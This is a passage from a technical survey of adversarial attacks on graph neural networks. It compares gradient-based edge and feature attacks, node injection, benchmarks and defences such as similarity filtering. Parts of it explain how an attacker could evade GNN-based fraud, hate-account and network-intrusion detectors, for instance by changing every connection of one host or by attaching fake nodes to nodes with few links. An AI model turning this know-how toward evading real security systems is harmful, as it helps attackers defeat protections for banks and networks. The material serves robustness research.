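5. Recompute the gradient on the changed graph and repeat until the budget runs out.

The same steps work for binary node features, except that there are no paired entries to add up.

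The greedy attack uses the size of the gradient, which FGSM discards, to choose an entry, and the sign to decide whether to switch it on or off. It computes a new gradient for each flip, so a budget of ten flips takes ten gradient computations. A graph result labelled FGSM is therefore weak evidence about the single signed step that researchers use on images.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, call their version GradArgmax. Message passing normally runs only over existing edges, so missing edges have no gradient. They therefore attach a coefficient to every pair of nodes, 1 if an edge exists and 0 if not. This leaves the network's output unchanged but lets the attacker compute a gradient for missing edges. One of their constraints allows edge flips only between nodes that are close together in the graph. In a friendship network, for instance,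 a new link between two people with no common friends might look suspicious.

Chen, Wu and colleagues proposed a similar method in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018), and later papers usually call it FGA. Zügner and colleagues use the name FGSM for a baseline that attacks the target node directly and keeps all entries binary. They give no further steps, so it is unclear whether the baseline recomputes the gradient after each flip.

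Wang, Luo and colleagues introduced the approximate fast gradient sign method (AFGSM) in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) for attackers who cannot edit existing nodes but can add new ones, such as fake accounts. They replace the neural network with a linear approximation and derive an approximate formula for the best edges and features of each new node. A new node starts with no edges or features, so the attack only switches them on. They report that AFGSM is much faster than earlier attacks adapted to the same task, and about as effective.

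### How the gradient misjudges a flip

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, use a single rectified linear unit to illustrate the problem. Raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0, as software usually computes it, is 0. A gradient attack would therefore score this flip as having no effect.

Edges cause an additional error because they change how the network averages. In a constructed example, a node averages its own score of 1 with its only neighbour's score of 3, giving a mean of 2. An attacker who wants to lower the mean with one flip can either add a neighbour with a score of 0.2 or remove the existing one.

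| Flip | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neighbour with score 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Remove the neighbour with score 3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The gradient attack adds the new neighbour, although removing the old one would lower the mean by much more.

When the node averages W scores with mean m, the gradient overstates the effect of every addition and understates the effect of every removal. The gradient for a node with score s is (s − m)/W. Adding that node actually changes the mean by (s − m)/(W + 1), because the new score also increases the number of scores in the average. Removing a node with score s changes the mean by −(s − m)/(W − 1). With two scores, the predicted effect of an addition is 1.5 times the actual one, and the predicted effect of a removal is half the actual one. With 20 scores, each prediction is off by only 5%.

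This bias may push gradient attacks towards adding edges, but it can't be the only reason they do so. Wu and colleagues observed that all the attacks they tested tended to add edges. One of these was Nettack, the main attack of Zügner and his co-authors, which computes the exact effect of each flip on a simplified model.

In the averaging example, the gradient at least has the correct sign, but when Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient of individual edges against the actual change in loss, the signs disagreed for some edges. In *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) state as a general proposition that choosing edges by their gradient is not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective. Their attack aims to make a network's predictions more biased between groups of people, and it measures how much each candidate flip actually changes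 that bias.

The one-input loss from the previous section, J(x) = x − 5x², shows how a flip can lower the loss even when the gradient predicts a rise. At x = 0 the gradient is 1, so flipping x to 1 is predicted to raise the loss by 1, but the loss falls by 4. On an image, the attacker could try a smaller ε, but a flip always has size 1. The proposition does not establish how often this happens in practice. An attacker who checks the loss after each flip can undo the harmful ones.

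The gradient is less error-prone for binary node features than for edges. Changing whether a document contains a word doesn't change the averaging weights, so only the network's nonlinear functions can make the gradient wrong. Zügner and colleagues use a surrogate model without these functions, so for a fixed pair of classes, its scores are linear in the features and the gradient gives the exact effect of each feature flip.

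### Exact scores on a simplified network

Nettack also picks one flip at a time, but it replaces the gradient estimate with a calculation. It removes the nonlinear function from a two-layer graph convolutional network, so that the class scores become

Z = Â²XW

where Â is the scaled adjacency matrix, X holds the node features and W is a single matrix of learned weights. The attacker computes the target's new scores for every permitted flip and chooses the flip that most favours a wrong class. This is feasible because one edge changes only a few entries of Â², and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each of them in constant time.

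"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" tested Nettack and an FGSM baseline on citation graphs and on Polblogs, a network of political blogs that has no node features. Each of five random splits of the data had 40 correctly classified targets, made up of the 10 with the largest classification margins, the 10 with the smallest and 20 chosen at random. An attack could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two. The final network was trained on the attacked graph, so this was a poisoning attack. The table gives the share of targets that a graph convolutional network still classified correctly.

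| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| FGSM baseline | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Nettack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

On Cora-ML, a version of the Cora graph, FGSM and Nettack both succeeded on almost every target, and their success counts differed by about four in 200. A column network, which has a different architecture, still classified 18% of targets correctly when trained with FGSM's changes and 17% when trained with Nettack's.

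FGSM did much worse on Polblogs, where it left 41% of the targets correctly classified. The random attack left fewer, although it used information about which nodes belonged to other classes. Zügner and colleagues attribute FGSM's weaker results to the gradient's errors on discrete data. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because they don't specify which model and loss they used to compute the FGSM gradients.

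### Integrated gradients

Wu and colleagues try to correct the gradient by measuring it at several points between 0 and 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced this method, called integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to explain the outputs of neural networks.

1. Choose a baseline matrix. To score removals, use a graph with no edges. To score additions, use a graph in which every possible edge is present.
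2. Place m evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the current adjacency matrix. The matrices along this line have fractional entries.
3. Compute the gradient of the network's output at each point.
4. For each entry, average these gradients and multiply the average by the size of the flip.
5. Rank the possible flips by this score and carry out the best ones until the budget runs out.

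In the printed algorithm, the attacker computes the scores once and then works down the list, without recomputing them after each flip.

In the averaging example, four points give estimates of −0.67 for adding the new neighbour and −0.83 for removing the old one, so the ranking is now correct. With 20 points, the estimates are −0.61 and −0.96, close to the actual changes of −0.6 and −1.0. For the rectified linear unit, nearly all the points have a gradient of 1, so the average is close to the actual change of 1.

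The estimates in the example are this good because each line changes only one edge. In a real graph, all the existing edges are weakened together until the graph is empty, so an edge's score also depends on networks in which neighbouring edges are partly missing. The baseline for additions is even further from the data, since it links every document to every other. The scores are therefore approximations of what a single flip would do.

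Wu and colleagues compared ordinary gradients and integrated gradients with a brute-force calculation for one target node. For the brute-force calculation, they removed one edge or node at a time and recorded the change in the prediction. The ordinary gradient gave almost every edge some importance, but the brute-force calculation showed that most edges did not matter. Integrated gradients with 20 steps agreed well with the brute-force result.

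Integrated gradients are faster than brute force. Testing every possible link of one Cora document takes 2,707 runs of the network, and testing every pair of documents takes about 3.7 million. Integrated gradients score all the entries with m gradient computations for each baseline, where m is the number of steps used to approximate the integral.

### Does the 2019 comparison show that FGSM fails on graphs?

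Wu and colleagues tested their method on 40 target nodes per graph, chosen by margin as Nettack's were. They used 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation, and retrained the network after each attack.

They compared FGSM and Nettack with two versions of JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach. JSMA uses the gradient of the model's output rather than the gradient of its loss, and it is used here to lower the probability of the class the model currently predicts. The plain version uses ordinary gradients, and IG-JSMA uses integrated gradients. The margin below is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, so −1 is the best possible result for an attacker.

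| Attack | CORA-ML accuracy | CORA-ML margin | Citeseer accuracy | Citeseer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.025 | −0.833 | 0.025 | −0.777 |
| JSMA | 0 | −0.828 | 0.05 | −0.806 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | −0.839 | 0.025 | −0.787 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | −0.897 | 0.025 | −0.876 |

With 40 targets, an accuracy of 0.025 means the network classified one node correctly. IG-JSMA therefore caused a misclassification on one more CORA-ML target than FGSM did, and the two attacks tied on Citeseer. Plain JSMA also reached zero accuracy on CORA-ML, so integrated gradients were not needed to make the network misclassify every target there.

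IG-JSMA lowered the targets' margins slightly more than FGSM did. On CORA-ML, the average margin was 0.693 before the attacks. FGSM lowered it by 1.526 and IG-JSMA by 1.590, so FGSM's reduction was 96% as large. On Citeseer, it was about 93% as large. IG-JSMA's results also varied less between nodes on CORA-ML, with a spread of 0.114 compared with 0.210 for FGSM.

Even this small gap doesn't measure the effect of integrated gradients alone, because one attack uses the loss and the other uses the output. Wu and colleagues define a version of FGSM with integrated gradients, IG-FGSM, that would allow a cleaner comparison, but their tables don't include it.

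A separate test of the two JSMA versions is more informative because they differ only in whether they use plain or integrated gradients. On 100 random nodes per graph, the network still classified 4% of the CORA nodes correctly after plain JSMA and none after IG-JSMA, the integrated version. The figures were 6% and 1% on Citeseer, and 4% and 1% on Polblogs.

Integrated gradients probably choose better flips, but the greedy gradient attack still works, fooling the network on 39 of 40 targets. The Polblogs result of Zügner and colleagues is stronger evidence against greedy gradients, though its cause is uncertain.

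### Filtering out the added edges

Wu and colleagues noticed that the attacks mostly linked the target to documents with different words and labels. In one example, Nettack attacked a node with three links. It removed a link to a similar document and added links to two documents that shared no words with the target.

This led to a simple defence. Before training, the defender deletes every link between documents with a Jaccard similarity of zero, meaning that they have no words in common. On clean graphs, accuracy hardly changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on CORA-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer.

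The filter raised the share of correctly classified CORA-ML targets from 2.5% to 62.5% under FGSM and from zero to 75% under IG-JSMA. FGSM thus became the more harmful of the two attacks on these targets, so a ranking of attacks on an undefended network may not hold for a defended one.

The attackers in this test did not know about the filter. An attacker who knew about it could choose to link the target only to documents that share at least one word with the target, and the filter would leave those links in place.

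Later tests were less favourable to the filter. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran seven attacks on three citation graphs. The filtered network's misclassification rate averaged 24.8% with one flip and 50.9% with five, compared with 27.8% and 52.2% for four undefended networks. These averages cover different architectures, so the small difference only roughly indicates how much the filter helps.

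Similarity filters also assume that linked nodes resemble each other. This is true of homophilic graphs, such as citation networks, where most links join nodes of the same class, but not of heterophilic graphs, where most links join nodes of different classes. GNNGuard, a defence that also weakens links between dissimilar nodes, deleted every edge of one heterophilic graph in the benchmark. All the attacks then had a misclassification rate of zero, because no edges were left through which a change could spread.

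### Relaxed attacks and large graphs

Projected gradient descent can also attack edges if the attacker allows fractional values during the search. Xu, Chen and colleagues did this in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019). The attacker gives every possible edge flip a weight between 0 and 1, takes gradient steps on the weights, and after each step projects them so that their sum stays within the budget. At the end, the attacker samples the actual flips using the weights as probabilities.

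Like integrated gradients, this search measures the gradient at intermediate values. Its weakness is the last step, where fractional weights must be converted into whole flips. With a budget of one flip, the search may end with ten flips at a weight of 0.1 each. Together they may raise the loss a lot, but the attacker can carry out only one of them.

Both FGA and this form of PGD also need a lot of memory, because they store a value for every pair of nodes. The adjacency matrix of OGB-arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, has about 29 billion entries. Ngo and colleagues report that FGA would need more than 100 GiB on this graph, and both attacks ran out of memory.

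PR-BCD, from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* by Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), avoids this by working on a random block of possible flips at a time. It keeps the promising flips and replaces the rest with new ones. On OGB-arXiv with one flip, PR-BCD caused a 23.3% misclassification rate in a graph convolutional network. SGA, a gradient attack that considers only a small part of the graph around the target, reached 36.7%.

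Geisler and his co-authors also found that the usual loss can waste much of the budget when the attacker wants to lower accuracy on the whole graph. For a single target and two classes, though, the standard cross-entropy loss and the margin give the same ranking of flips, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the negative margin multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, which is the same for every entry.

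With many targets, this number differs from node to node. It is 0.01 for a node whose correct class has a probability of 0.99, and 0.95 for one whose correct class has a probability of 0.05. The second node is already misclassified, yet it has 95 times as much weight in the total gradient. A greedy attacker may therefore use flips on nodes that the network already gets wrong. Geisler and colleagues report that losses better suited to this task can double the strength of the attack. A gradient attack on a whole graph may therefore be weak because of a poor loss, not because the gradient is unreliable.

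### How greedy gradients rank against newer attacks

Ngo and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier papers had used different targets, data splits and network settings, which made their results hard to compare. They tuned every network on validation data and averaged over five splits with three runs each. For each run they chose 50 correctly classified targets: 10 each with the most links, the fewest links, the largest margins and the smallest margins, plus 10 at random. The attackers had no access to the target network and computed their changes on a surrogate.

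The table shows the percentage of targets that a graph convolutional network misclassified after a single edge flip, without retraining. FGA needs only one gradient to choose one flip, so this setting is the closest counterpart to a single FGSM step. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are homophilic citation graphs. Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilic graphs of linked Wikipedia pages.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
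|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |

L¹D-RND is a simple baseline that uses no gradients. It randomly decides whether to add or remove an edge, then chooses the edge based on the number of links or the features of a random sample of nodes.

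On the citation graphs, FGA was within three percentage points of Nettack and did slightly better on PubMed. On the Wikipedia graphs, Nettack's exact scores were almost useless, while FGA fooled the network on more than 60% of the targets. One possible reason is that Nettack's scores are exact only for its linear surrogate, which may be a poor substitute for the real network on heterophilic graphs.

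On homophilic graphs, FGA ranked second of the seven attacks, with an average rank of 3.10 across budgets and target networks, behind Nettack at 1.64. On heterophilic graphs, FGA ranked first at 1.92, and Nettack fell to 5.48. L¹D-RND ranked last on homophilic graphs but averaged 2.33 on heterophilic ones, so an attack can rank well on heterophilic graphs without a good gradient.

The results for node features were similar. Ngo and colleagues tested feature versions of five attacks on the citation graphs. Nettack had the best average rank, 1.52, and FGA came second with 2.56. PGD and SGA did much worse. PGD may lose much of its progress on binary inputs when it turns fractional weights into flips. On images, PGD doing worse than FGA would instead suggest masked gradients or a faulty attack. FGA also recomputes its gradient after each flip, so with larger budgets it is an iterative attack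 too.

FGA was also fast. With one edge flip on PubMed, it attacked 50 targets in 14 seconds, while Nettack took 424 seconds and PGD took 4,115. This makes FGA a reasonable baseline for graphs whose full adjacency matrix fits in memory.

All these attacks worked much better on nodes with few links. In the feature tests, the average success rate was 94.85% on nodes with few links and 11.92% on nodes with many. The first figure is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' statement that feature changes alone generally failed to change the predicted class. On Cora, the three strongest edge attacks had an average misclassification rate of 88% for nodes with one link, 61% for nodes with five and 18% for nodes with 15.

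Zügner et al. and Wu et al. chose some of their 40 targets by margin and the rest at random, so they may have tested few nodes with many links. Ngo et al. found that attack success fell by 9.8% on average when they also considered the number of links in choosing targets.

The budget matters just as much, because a single change has less effect on a node with many neighbours. Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five flips per target, while Zügner and colleagues allowed as many flips as the target had links, plus two. Under that more generous rule, only 5% of targets with 100 or more links were still classified correctly after the Nettack attack.

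## How does averaging over neighbours change an attack on numeric node features?

FGSM runs unchanged on node features that are real numbers, such as word frequencies. But a graph neural network averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, so changing one node's features has only a partial effect on that node's prediction. A perturbation of the same size ε can flip the label of a node with one link but barely affect a node with nine. An attacker who also controls the neighbours can counteract this by changing their features too, so the measured robustness depends heavily on which nodes the attacker may change.

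### One averaging layer

Take a graph in which every node has d links, and a single graph convolutional layer without a nonlinear function. Each node also has an edge to itself, so every nonzero entry of Â is 1/(d + 1) and the layer computes a plain average. For two classes, let w be the weight vector of the correct class minus that of the wrong one. The target's margin is

m = w · (x₀ + x₁ + … + x_d) / (d + 1)

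where x₀ holds the target's own features and x₁ to x_d hold its neighbours' features.

If the attacker changes only the target, FGSM lowers w·x₀ by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the logistic model. Averaging divides this effect by d + 1, so the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁/(d + 1). If the attacker changes k of the d + 1 nodes, the margin falls by k times as much.

The table shows the result for ε‖w‖₁ = 2 and a margin of 0.5.

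| Links per node | Nodes changed | Fall in margin | New margin | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target only | 1.0 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 9 | Target only | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| 9 | Target and two neighbours | 0.6 | −0.1 | Yes |
| 9 | Target and all nine neighbours | 2.0 | −1.5 | Yes |

The target node in the second row is robust to an attacker who controls only that node and has this budget. The layer is linear, so FGSM still finds the worst possible change to the target's features, which rules out gradient masking.

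Shrinking the weights would not have the same benefit. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) point out in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* that it reduces the attack's effect and the clean margins by the same factor.

The full shift of 2.0 in the last row depends on the max-norm budget, which allows every additional node to change by ε. If the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of all the changes together, spreading them over ten nodes would be √10 (about 3.2) times as effective as changing the target alone.

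In a real graph, nodes have different numbers of links. If the target has d links, its own features have weight 1/(d + 1), and those of a neighbour with d′ links have weight 1/√((d + 1)(d′ + 1)). When the target has nine links, its own features have weight 0.1 and those of a neighbour linked only to the target have weight 0.22, so changing that neighbour does more than twice as much damage as changing the target.

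### More layers and other ways of combining neighbours

For L layers without nonlinear functions, Mafi and his co-authors write the change in all the class scores as ÂᴸΔXW, where ΔX is the change to the feature matrix and W is the product of the layers' weight matrices. With two layers, the features are averaged twice. If every node has nine links and the graph has no short cycles, the target's own features still have weight 0.1, each neighbour's have weight 0.02, and those of each node two links away have weight 0.01. Changing one neighbour in the example would lower the margin by only 0.04, but changing all 82 nodes within two links would again lower it by 2.

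A graph attention network (GAT) computes the averaging weights from the node features. If it gave the target's own features a weight of 0.6, changing them would lower the margin by 1.2 instead of 0.2. Changing the features can also change the weights, which makes the effect nonlinear and a single gradient less reliable.

Some networks take the largest value of each feature among the neighbours. A small change to one neighbour's value then changes the maximum by the full amount or not at all. Suppose the attacker's node has a value of 0.5 and the largest value is 0.6. The gradient for the attacker's node is zero, so FGSM does not change the feature, even though adding 0.25 would raise the maximum to 0.75.

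### Which nodes the attacker controls

An FGSM result on node features is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the attacker could change the target, one other node, newly added nodes or every node, and whether the attacker computed a separate change for each target. If a node has neighbours in two classes, its features may need to change in opposite directions to harm the predictions for both. Separate attacks can use a different direction for each neighbour, but a single change to the whole graph has to balance the two effects.

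What an attacker can realistically change depends on the application. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which studies edge attacks on graph networks, gives the example of a bank's fraud detection system. An attacker might fake transactions, which are edges, but would find it harder to change a node feature such as a user's age.

### Attacks through a single node

*Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) tests how much harm an attacker can do by changing the features of one node. Two of its datasets, PubMed and Twitter, have real-valued features. PubMed's features are word frequencies weighted by how distinctive each word is. Twitter is a network of users in which the task is to detect hateful accounts.

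Their attack takes up to 20 gradient steps and does not use the sign function, so it is stronger than FGSM in one respect. It is also more restricted, because it may change at most 5% of a node's features on PubMed and 10% on Twitter. FGSM would change almost every word frequency slightly, and Finkelshtein and his co-authors argue that a short post with traces of so many words would be easy to detect. They also rebuilt the Twitter features from the original text, because the published features were averages of word embeddings, which an attacker could change in ways that no real text would produce.

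The table gives the accuracy of a two-layer graph convolutional network on test nodes, averaged over five runs.

| Node or nodes changed | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| One random node, not a direct neighbour | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| One random node within reach | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Two random nodes | 69.9% | 84.8% |
| Node with the largest gradient | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 66.0% | 55.8% |
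| The target itself | 46.3% | 80.1% |

On PubMed, where nodes have 4.5 links on average, changing the target did by far the most damage. On Twitter, where the average is 45.6, changing a well-chosen neighbour or other node was much more effective than changing the target. The averaging weights probably explain the difference. In a single layer, the features of a target with 46 links get a weight of about 0.02, while those of a neighbour with one link get about 0.10.

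On PubMed and both graphs with binary features, choosing the neighbour with the fewest links worked better than choosing by gradient. Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that one gradient step isn't enough to show which of several harmful nodes will be the most harmful after many steps.

The size of the effect is less certain than the ranking because the paper reports conflicting limits on how much each feature can change. The limit is 0.1 for both datasets in the main text, but 0.04 for PubMed and 0.01 for Twitter in the appendix.

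How a network combines neighbours' vectors also seems to matter. On PubMed, one random attacker node lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for the graph convolutional network, 6.1 for GAT and 18.2 for GIN, which adds up the vectors without dividing by the number of neighbours. This fits the derivation, since a sum does not dilute the change. However, GIN's accuracy without an attack was only 55.0%, so many of its correct answers may have had small margins.

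### Changing every node at once

Mafi and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the attacker may change the features of all nodes. They attacked a two-layer graph convolutional network and limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 10. Spread evenly over PubMed's 19,717 nodes, a change of that length is a change of length 0.07 per node.

FGM, the one-step attack for this budget, follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on two graphs with real-valued features.

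| Attack | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| FGM, one step | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| SepAttack, no gradient | 57.4 | 43.7 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 76.2 | 64.1 |

One FGM step did about two-thirds as much damage as PGD on Cora-ML and three-quarters as much on PubMed. FGM can therefore show that these networks are vulnerable, but it considerably underestimates how vulnerable they are.

SepAttack, the method the paper proposes, uses a formula instead of a gradient. For a network without nonlinear functions, Mafi and colleagues prove that the change with the largest effect on the network's output moves every node's features in the same direction, by an amount proportional to √(d + 1), where d is the node's number of links. A node with nine links should therefore change about 2.2 times as much as a node with one. This is compatible with the finding of Ngo and colleagues that feature attacks mostly fail on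 nodes with many links. Such a node is hard to attack as a target because its neighbours dilute the change, but changing its features is useful to an attacker because they reach many other nodes.

Mafi and his co-authors also computed the perturbations on the graph convolutional network and applied them to four other architectures, including GAT. All three attacks kept nearly their full effect on both graphs, but on graphs with binary features, SepAttack kept only 21–69% of its effect.

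### Injected nodes

*TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) attacks a graph by adding new nodes, such as fake papers in a citation network. Its setting comes from the KDD-CUP 2020 competition, in which the attacker may add 500 nodes with up to 100 links each and choose their features within a fixed range. The attacker doesn't know the target models, so it computes the whole attack on a surrogate model.

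TDGIA adds new nodes in batches. For each batch, it first chooses which existing nodes to link to, preferring those with few links and those that the surrogate still classifies correctly. It then optimises the new nodes' features. The preference for few links relies on the dilution derived above. With the paper's settings, a node with one link gets a vulnerability score 4.6 times as high as a node with nine.

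The FGSM baseline links the new nodes to random targets and optimises only their features. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off accuracy. Each figure is an average over several target networks, with more weight on the robust ones. AFGSM is the approximate method for added nodes described in the previous section.

| Attack | ogbn-arxiv | KDD-CUP | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
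| FGSM baseline | 2.72 | 3.53 | 1.82 |
| AFGSM | 4.38 | 3.83 | 2.01 |
| TDGIA | 12.81 | 8.08 | 7.48 |

TDGIA's lead over FGSM was 10.1 points on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph, but 4.6 on KDD-CUP and 5.7 on Reddit. Zou and colleagues also report a lead of more than 10 points on KDD-CUP when they varied the number of added nodes. That test used seven standard networks, while the table's KDD-CUP figures come from the competition's 12 best defences.

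### What the smoothed objective changes

TDGIA also replaces the usual loss. A standard attack minimises ln p for each target, where p is the probability of the correct class. Zou and colleagues object that the derivative of ln p with respect to p is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. They minimise this instead:

max(r + ln p, 0)², with r = 4

The derivative of the new loss is zero once p falls below e⁻⁴ (about 0.018), so targets on which the attack has already succeeded no longer contribute to the gradient.

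The benefit probably comes from changing how much each target counts when the attacker adds up the gradients, not from preventing huge gradients. In a network that ends in a softmax, the derivative of ln p with respect to the correct class's score is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

| Probability of the correct class | Weight under ln p | Weight under the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
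| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

As in the edge attacks on whole graphs, the usual loss gives more weight to targets that the network already gets wrong, while the smoothed loss gives more weight to targets near the decision boundary. With a single target, smoothing only rescales the gradient, so it would not change an FGSM step unless p is already below the cutoff.

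TDGIA also smooths the limit on feature values. Ordinary clipping gives a feature a zero gradient once it passes the limit, so in an attack with many steps the feature can get stuck there. TDGIA instead keeps each feature within the range by passing it through a sine function.

Smoothing accounts for little of TDGIA's lead over FGSM. Adding it to the FGSM baseline on KDD-CUP increased the drop in accuracy only from 3.53 to 4.14 points. In a separate test, the choice of links almost doubled TDGIA's effect. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about where to attach new nodes, and provides little evidence about whether the gradient gives good features for them.

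### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Many of the same researchers then built a public benchmark, described in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021). In its injection tests, the attacker knows the graph but not the target network or the test nodes' labels, and may only add nodes after training. The benchmark divides the test nodes into three groups by their number of links.

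The results below are for grb-aminer, a citation graph with 659,574 papers and 100 real-valued features per paper. They show the average accuracy of ten networks, most of which have some form of defence. The column headings give the average number of links in each group, as listed in an appendix to *Graph Robustness Benchmark*.

| Attack | 2.0 links | 5.1 links | 13.3 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.12% | 67.15% | 73.67% |
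| Random baseline | 57.55% | 66.69% | 73.40% |
| FGSM | 57.63% | 66.78% | 73.39% |
| PGD | 57.66% | 66.78% | 73.39% |
| TDGIA | 52.44% | 65.28% | 73.17% |

FGSM did no better than the random baseline, which does not use a surrogate. Its results were also almost identical to PGD's because, according to the appendix, the benchmark runs "FGSM" for 1,000 to 5,000 steps of size 0.01. This makes it an iterative attack, so its weakness here cannot come from taking only one step.

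TDGIA's effect shrank from 6.7 points on the nodes with the fewest links to 0.5 on those with the most, as dilution would predict.

The weak attacks also hid a large difference in robustness between two networks. On the nodes with the fewest links, FGSM lowered an ordinary GAT's accuracy by only 1.4 points and did not lower an adversarially trained GAT's accuracy. TDGIA lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 17.5 points, from 59.9% to 42.4%, and that of the adversarially trained one by 0.1 points.

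## Why can an attack on the numeric features of edges have little effect?

FGSM can be applied without modification to edge features that are real numbers, but the perturbation may barely affect the model's decision. In E-GraphSAGE, a graph network that detects intrusions in computer networks, a connection's features reach the classifier only through averages over the connections of each of its two hosts. Changing the features of one connection between two busy hosts therefore has almost no effect, while changing those of all the connections of one host can have a large effect. Other models ignore edge features or pass their output to a separate detector that is not included in the gradient calculation. A small effect can also mean that the attack was poorly optimized or otherwise weak, and the published tests do not always rule this out.

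### How E-GraphSAGE classifies a connection

Network monitors often summarise traffic as flow records, each of which lists numbers for one connection, such as its duration, packet count and byte count. *E-GraphSAGE* (Lo, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) turns these records into a graph with endpoints as nodes and connections as edges. A graph neural network then labels each edge as benign or as part of an attack.

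1. Give every node the same starting vector, made up entirely of ones, because the records contain no features for the endpoints themselves.
2. At each node, average the feature vectors of all its edges.
3. Join this average to the node's current vector, multiply the result by a matrix of learned weights and replace negative numbers with zero. This gives the node a new vector of 128 numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a second weight matrix.
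5. For each edge, join the vectors of its two end nodes and compute the class probabilities from the resulting 256 numbers.

The last step does not use the edge's own features again, so two connections in the same direction between the same two nodes always get the same prediction, even if one is an ordinary download and the other an attack.

The printed formula for step 2 averages only edge features. The version in *Anomal-E* (Caville, Lo and colleagues, 2022) also includes the neighbours' vectors in the average, which lets a connection affect predictions further away. In both versions, a connection's own features affect its prediction only through averages.

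### A host with 1,000 connections

Without the nonlinear function, the network's score for "attack" is a weighted sum of the average features at the two ends of the connection, hosts A and B. Suppose the absolute weights add up to 2 at each end, each feature's weight has the same sign at both ends, and ε = 0.5. Shifting each average feature at one end by ε can then lower the score by 2 × 0.5 = 1. If that end has 1,000 connections and the attacker changes only one, the score falls by 0.001.

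The table starts from a score of 0.8, and the network reports an attack if the score is above zero. In the third row, only one of A's connections goes to B.

| Connections at A | Connections at B | Connections changed | New score | Attack hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | This one | 0.798 | No |
| 1 | 1,000 | This one | −0.201 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | All of A's | −0.201 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | All of A's and B's | −1.2 | Yes |

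In the first row, the attacker would need ε = 200 to hide the connection. As with node features, dilution makes the network truly robust to an attacker who can change only one connection, but not to one who controls all the connections at one end.

The amount of dilution depends on what counts as a node. Lo and colleagues use a separate node for each combination of IP address and port number. A web browser usually opens each connection from a new port, so the node at its end often has only one edge, as in the second row. *REAL-IoT* (Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi, 2025) instead uses one node per IP address, which puts all of a machine's connections into one average.

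Shared averages also limit an attack on many connections at once. If benign and malicious connections share a host, the host's average can't move in both directions, so pushing the benign connections towards "attack" may make the malicious ones easier to detect.

### Networks that handle edge features differently

The graph convolutional layer of Kipf and Welling ignores edge features, so the gradient of the loss with respect to them is exactly zero and FGSM leaves them unchanged. A network built from these layers really is insensitive to changes in edge features, but it also can't use the evidence in a connection's duration or byte count.

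A line graph can avoid this problem by turning each connection into a node, with the connection's features as node features, and linking two nodes if their connections share an endpoint. Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) test a network of this type, which they call LineGraphSAGE, in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. It keeps each node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours' vectors and applies separate weights to each, so a connection's own features reach the classifier without being averaged with its neighbours' features. The disadvantage is the size of the line graph, since a host with 1,000 connections produces 499,500 links.

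Some networks for financial transactions also preserve each edge's own features. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, describe a layer that computes

new edge vector = old edge vector + ½ × (learned update)

A change of ε to the first edge vector passes through the "old edge vector" term in full, however many transactions the two accounts have. The learned update may add to this change or partly cancel it.

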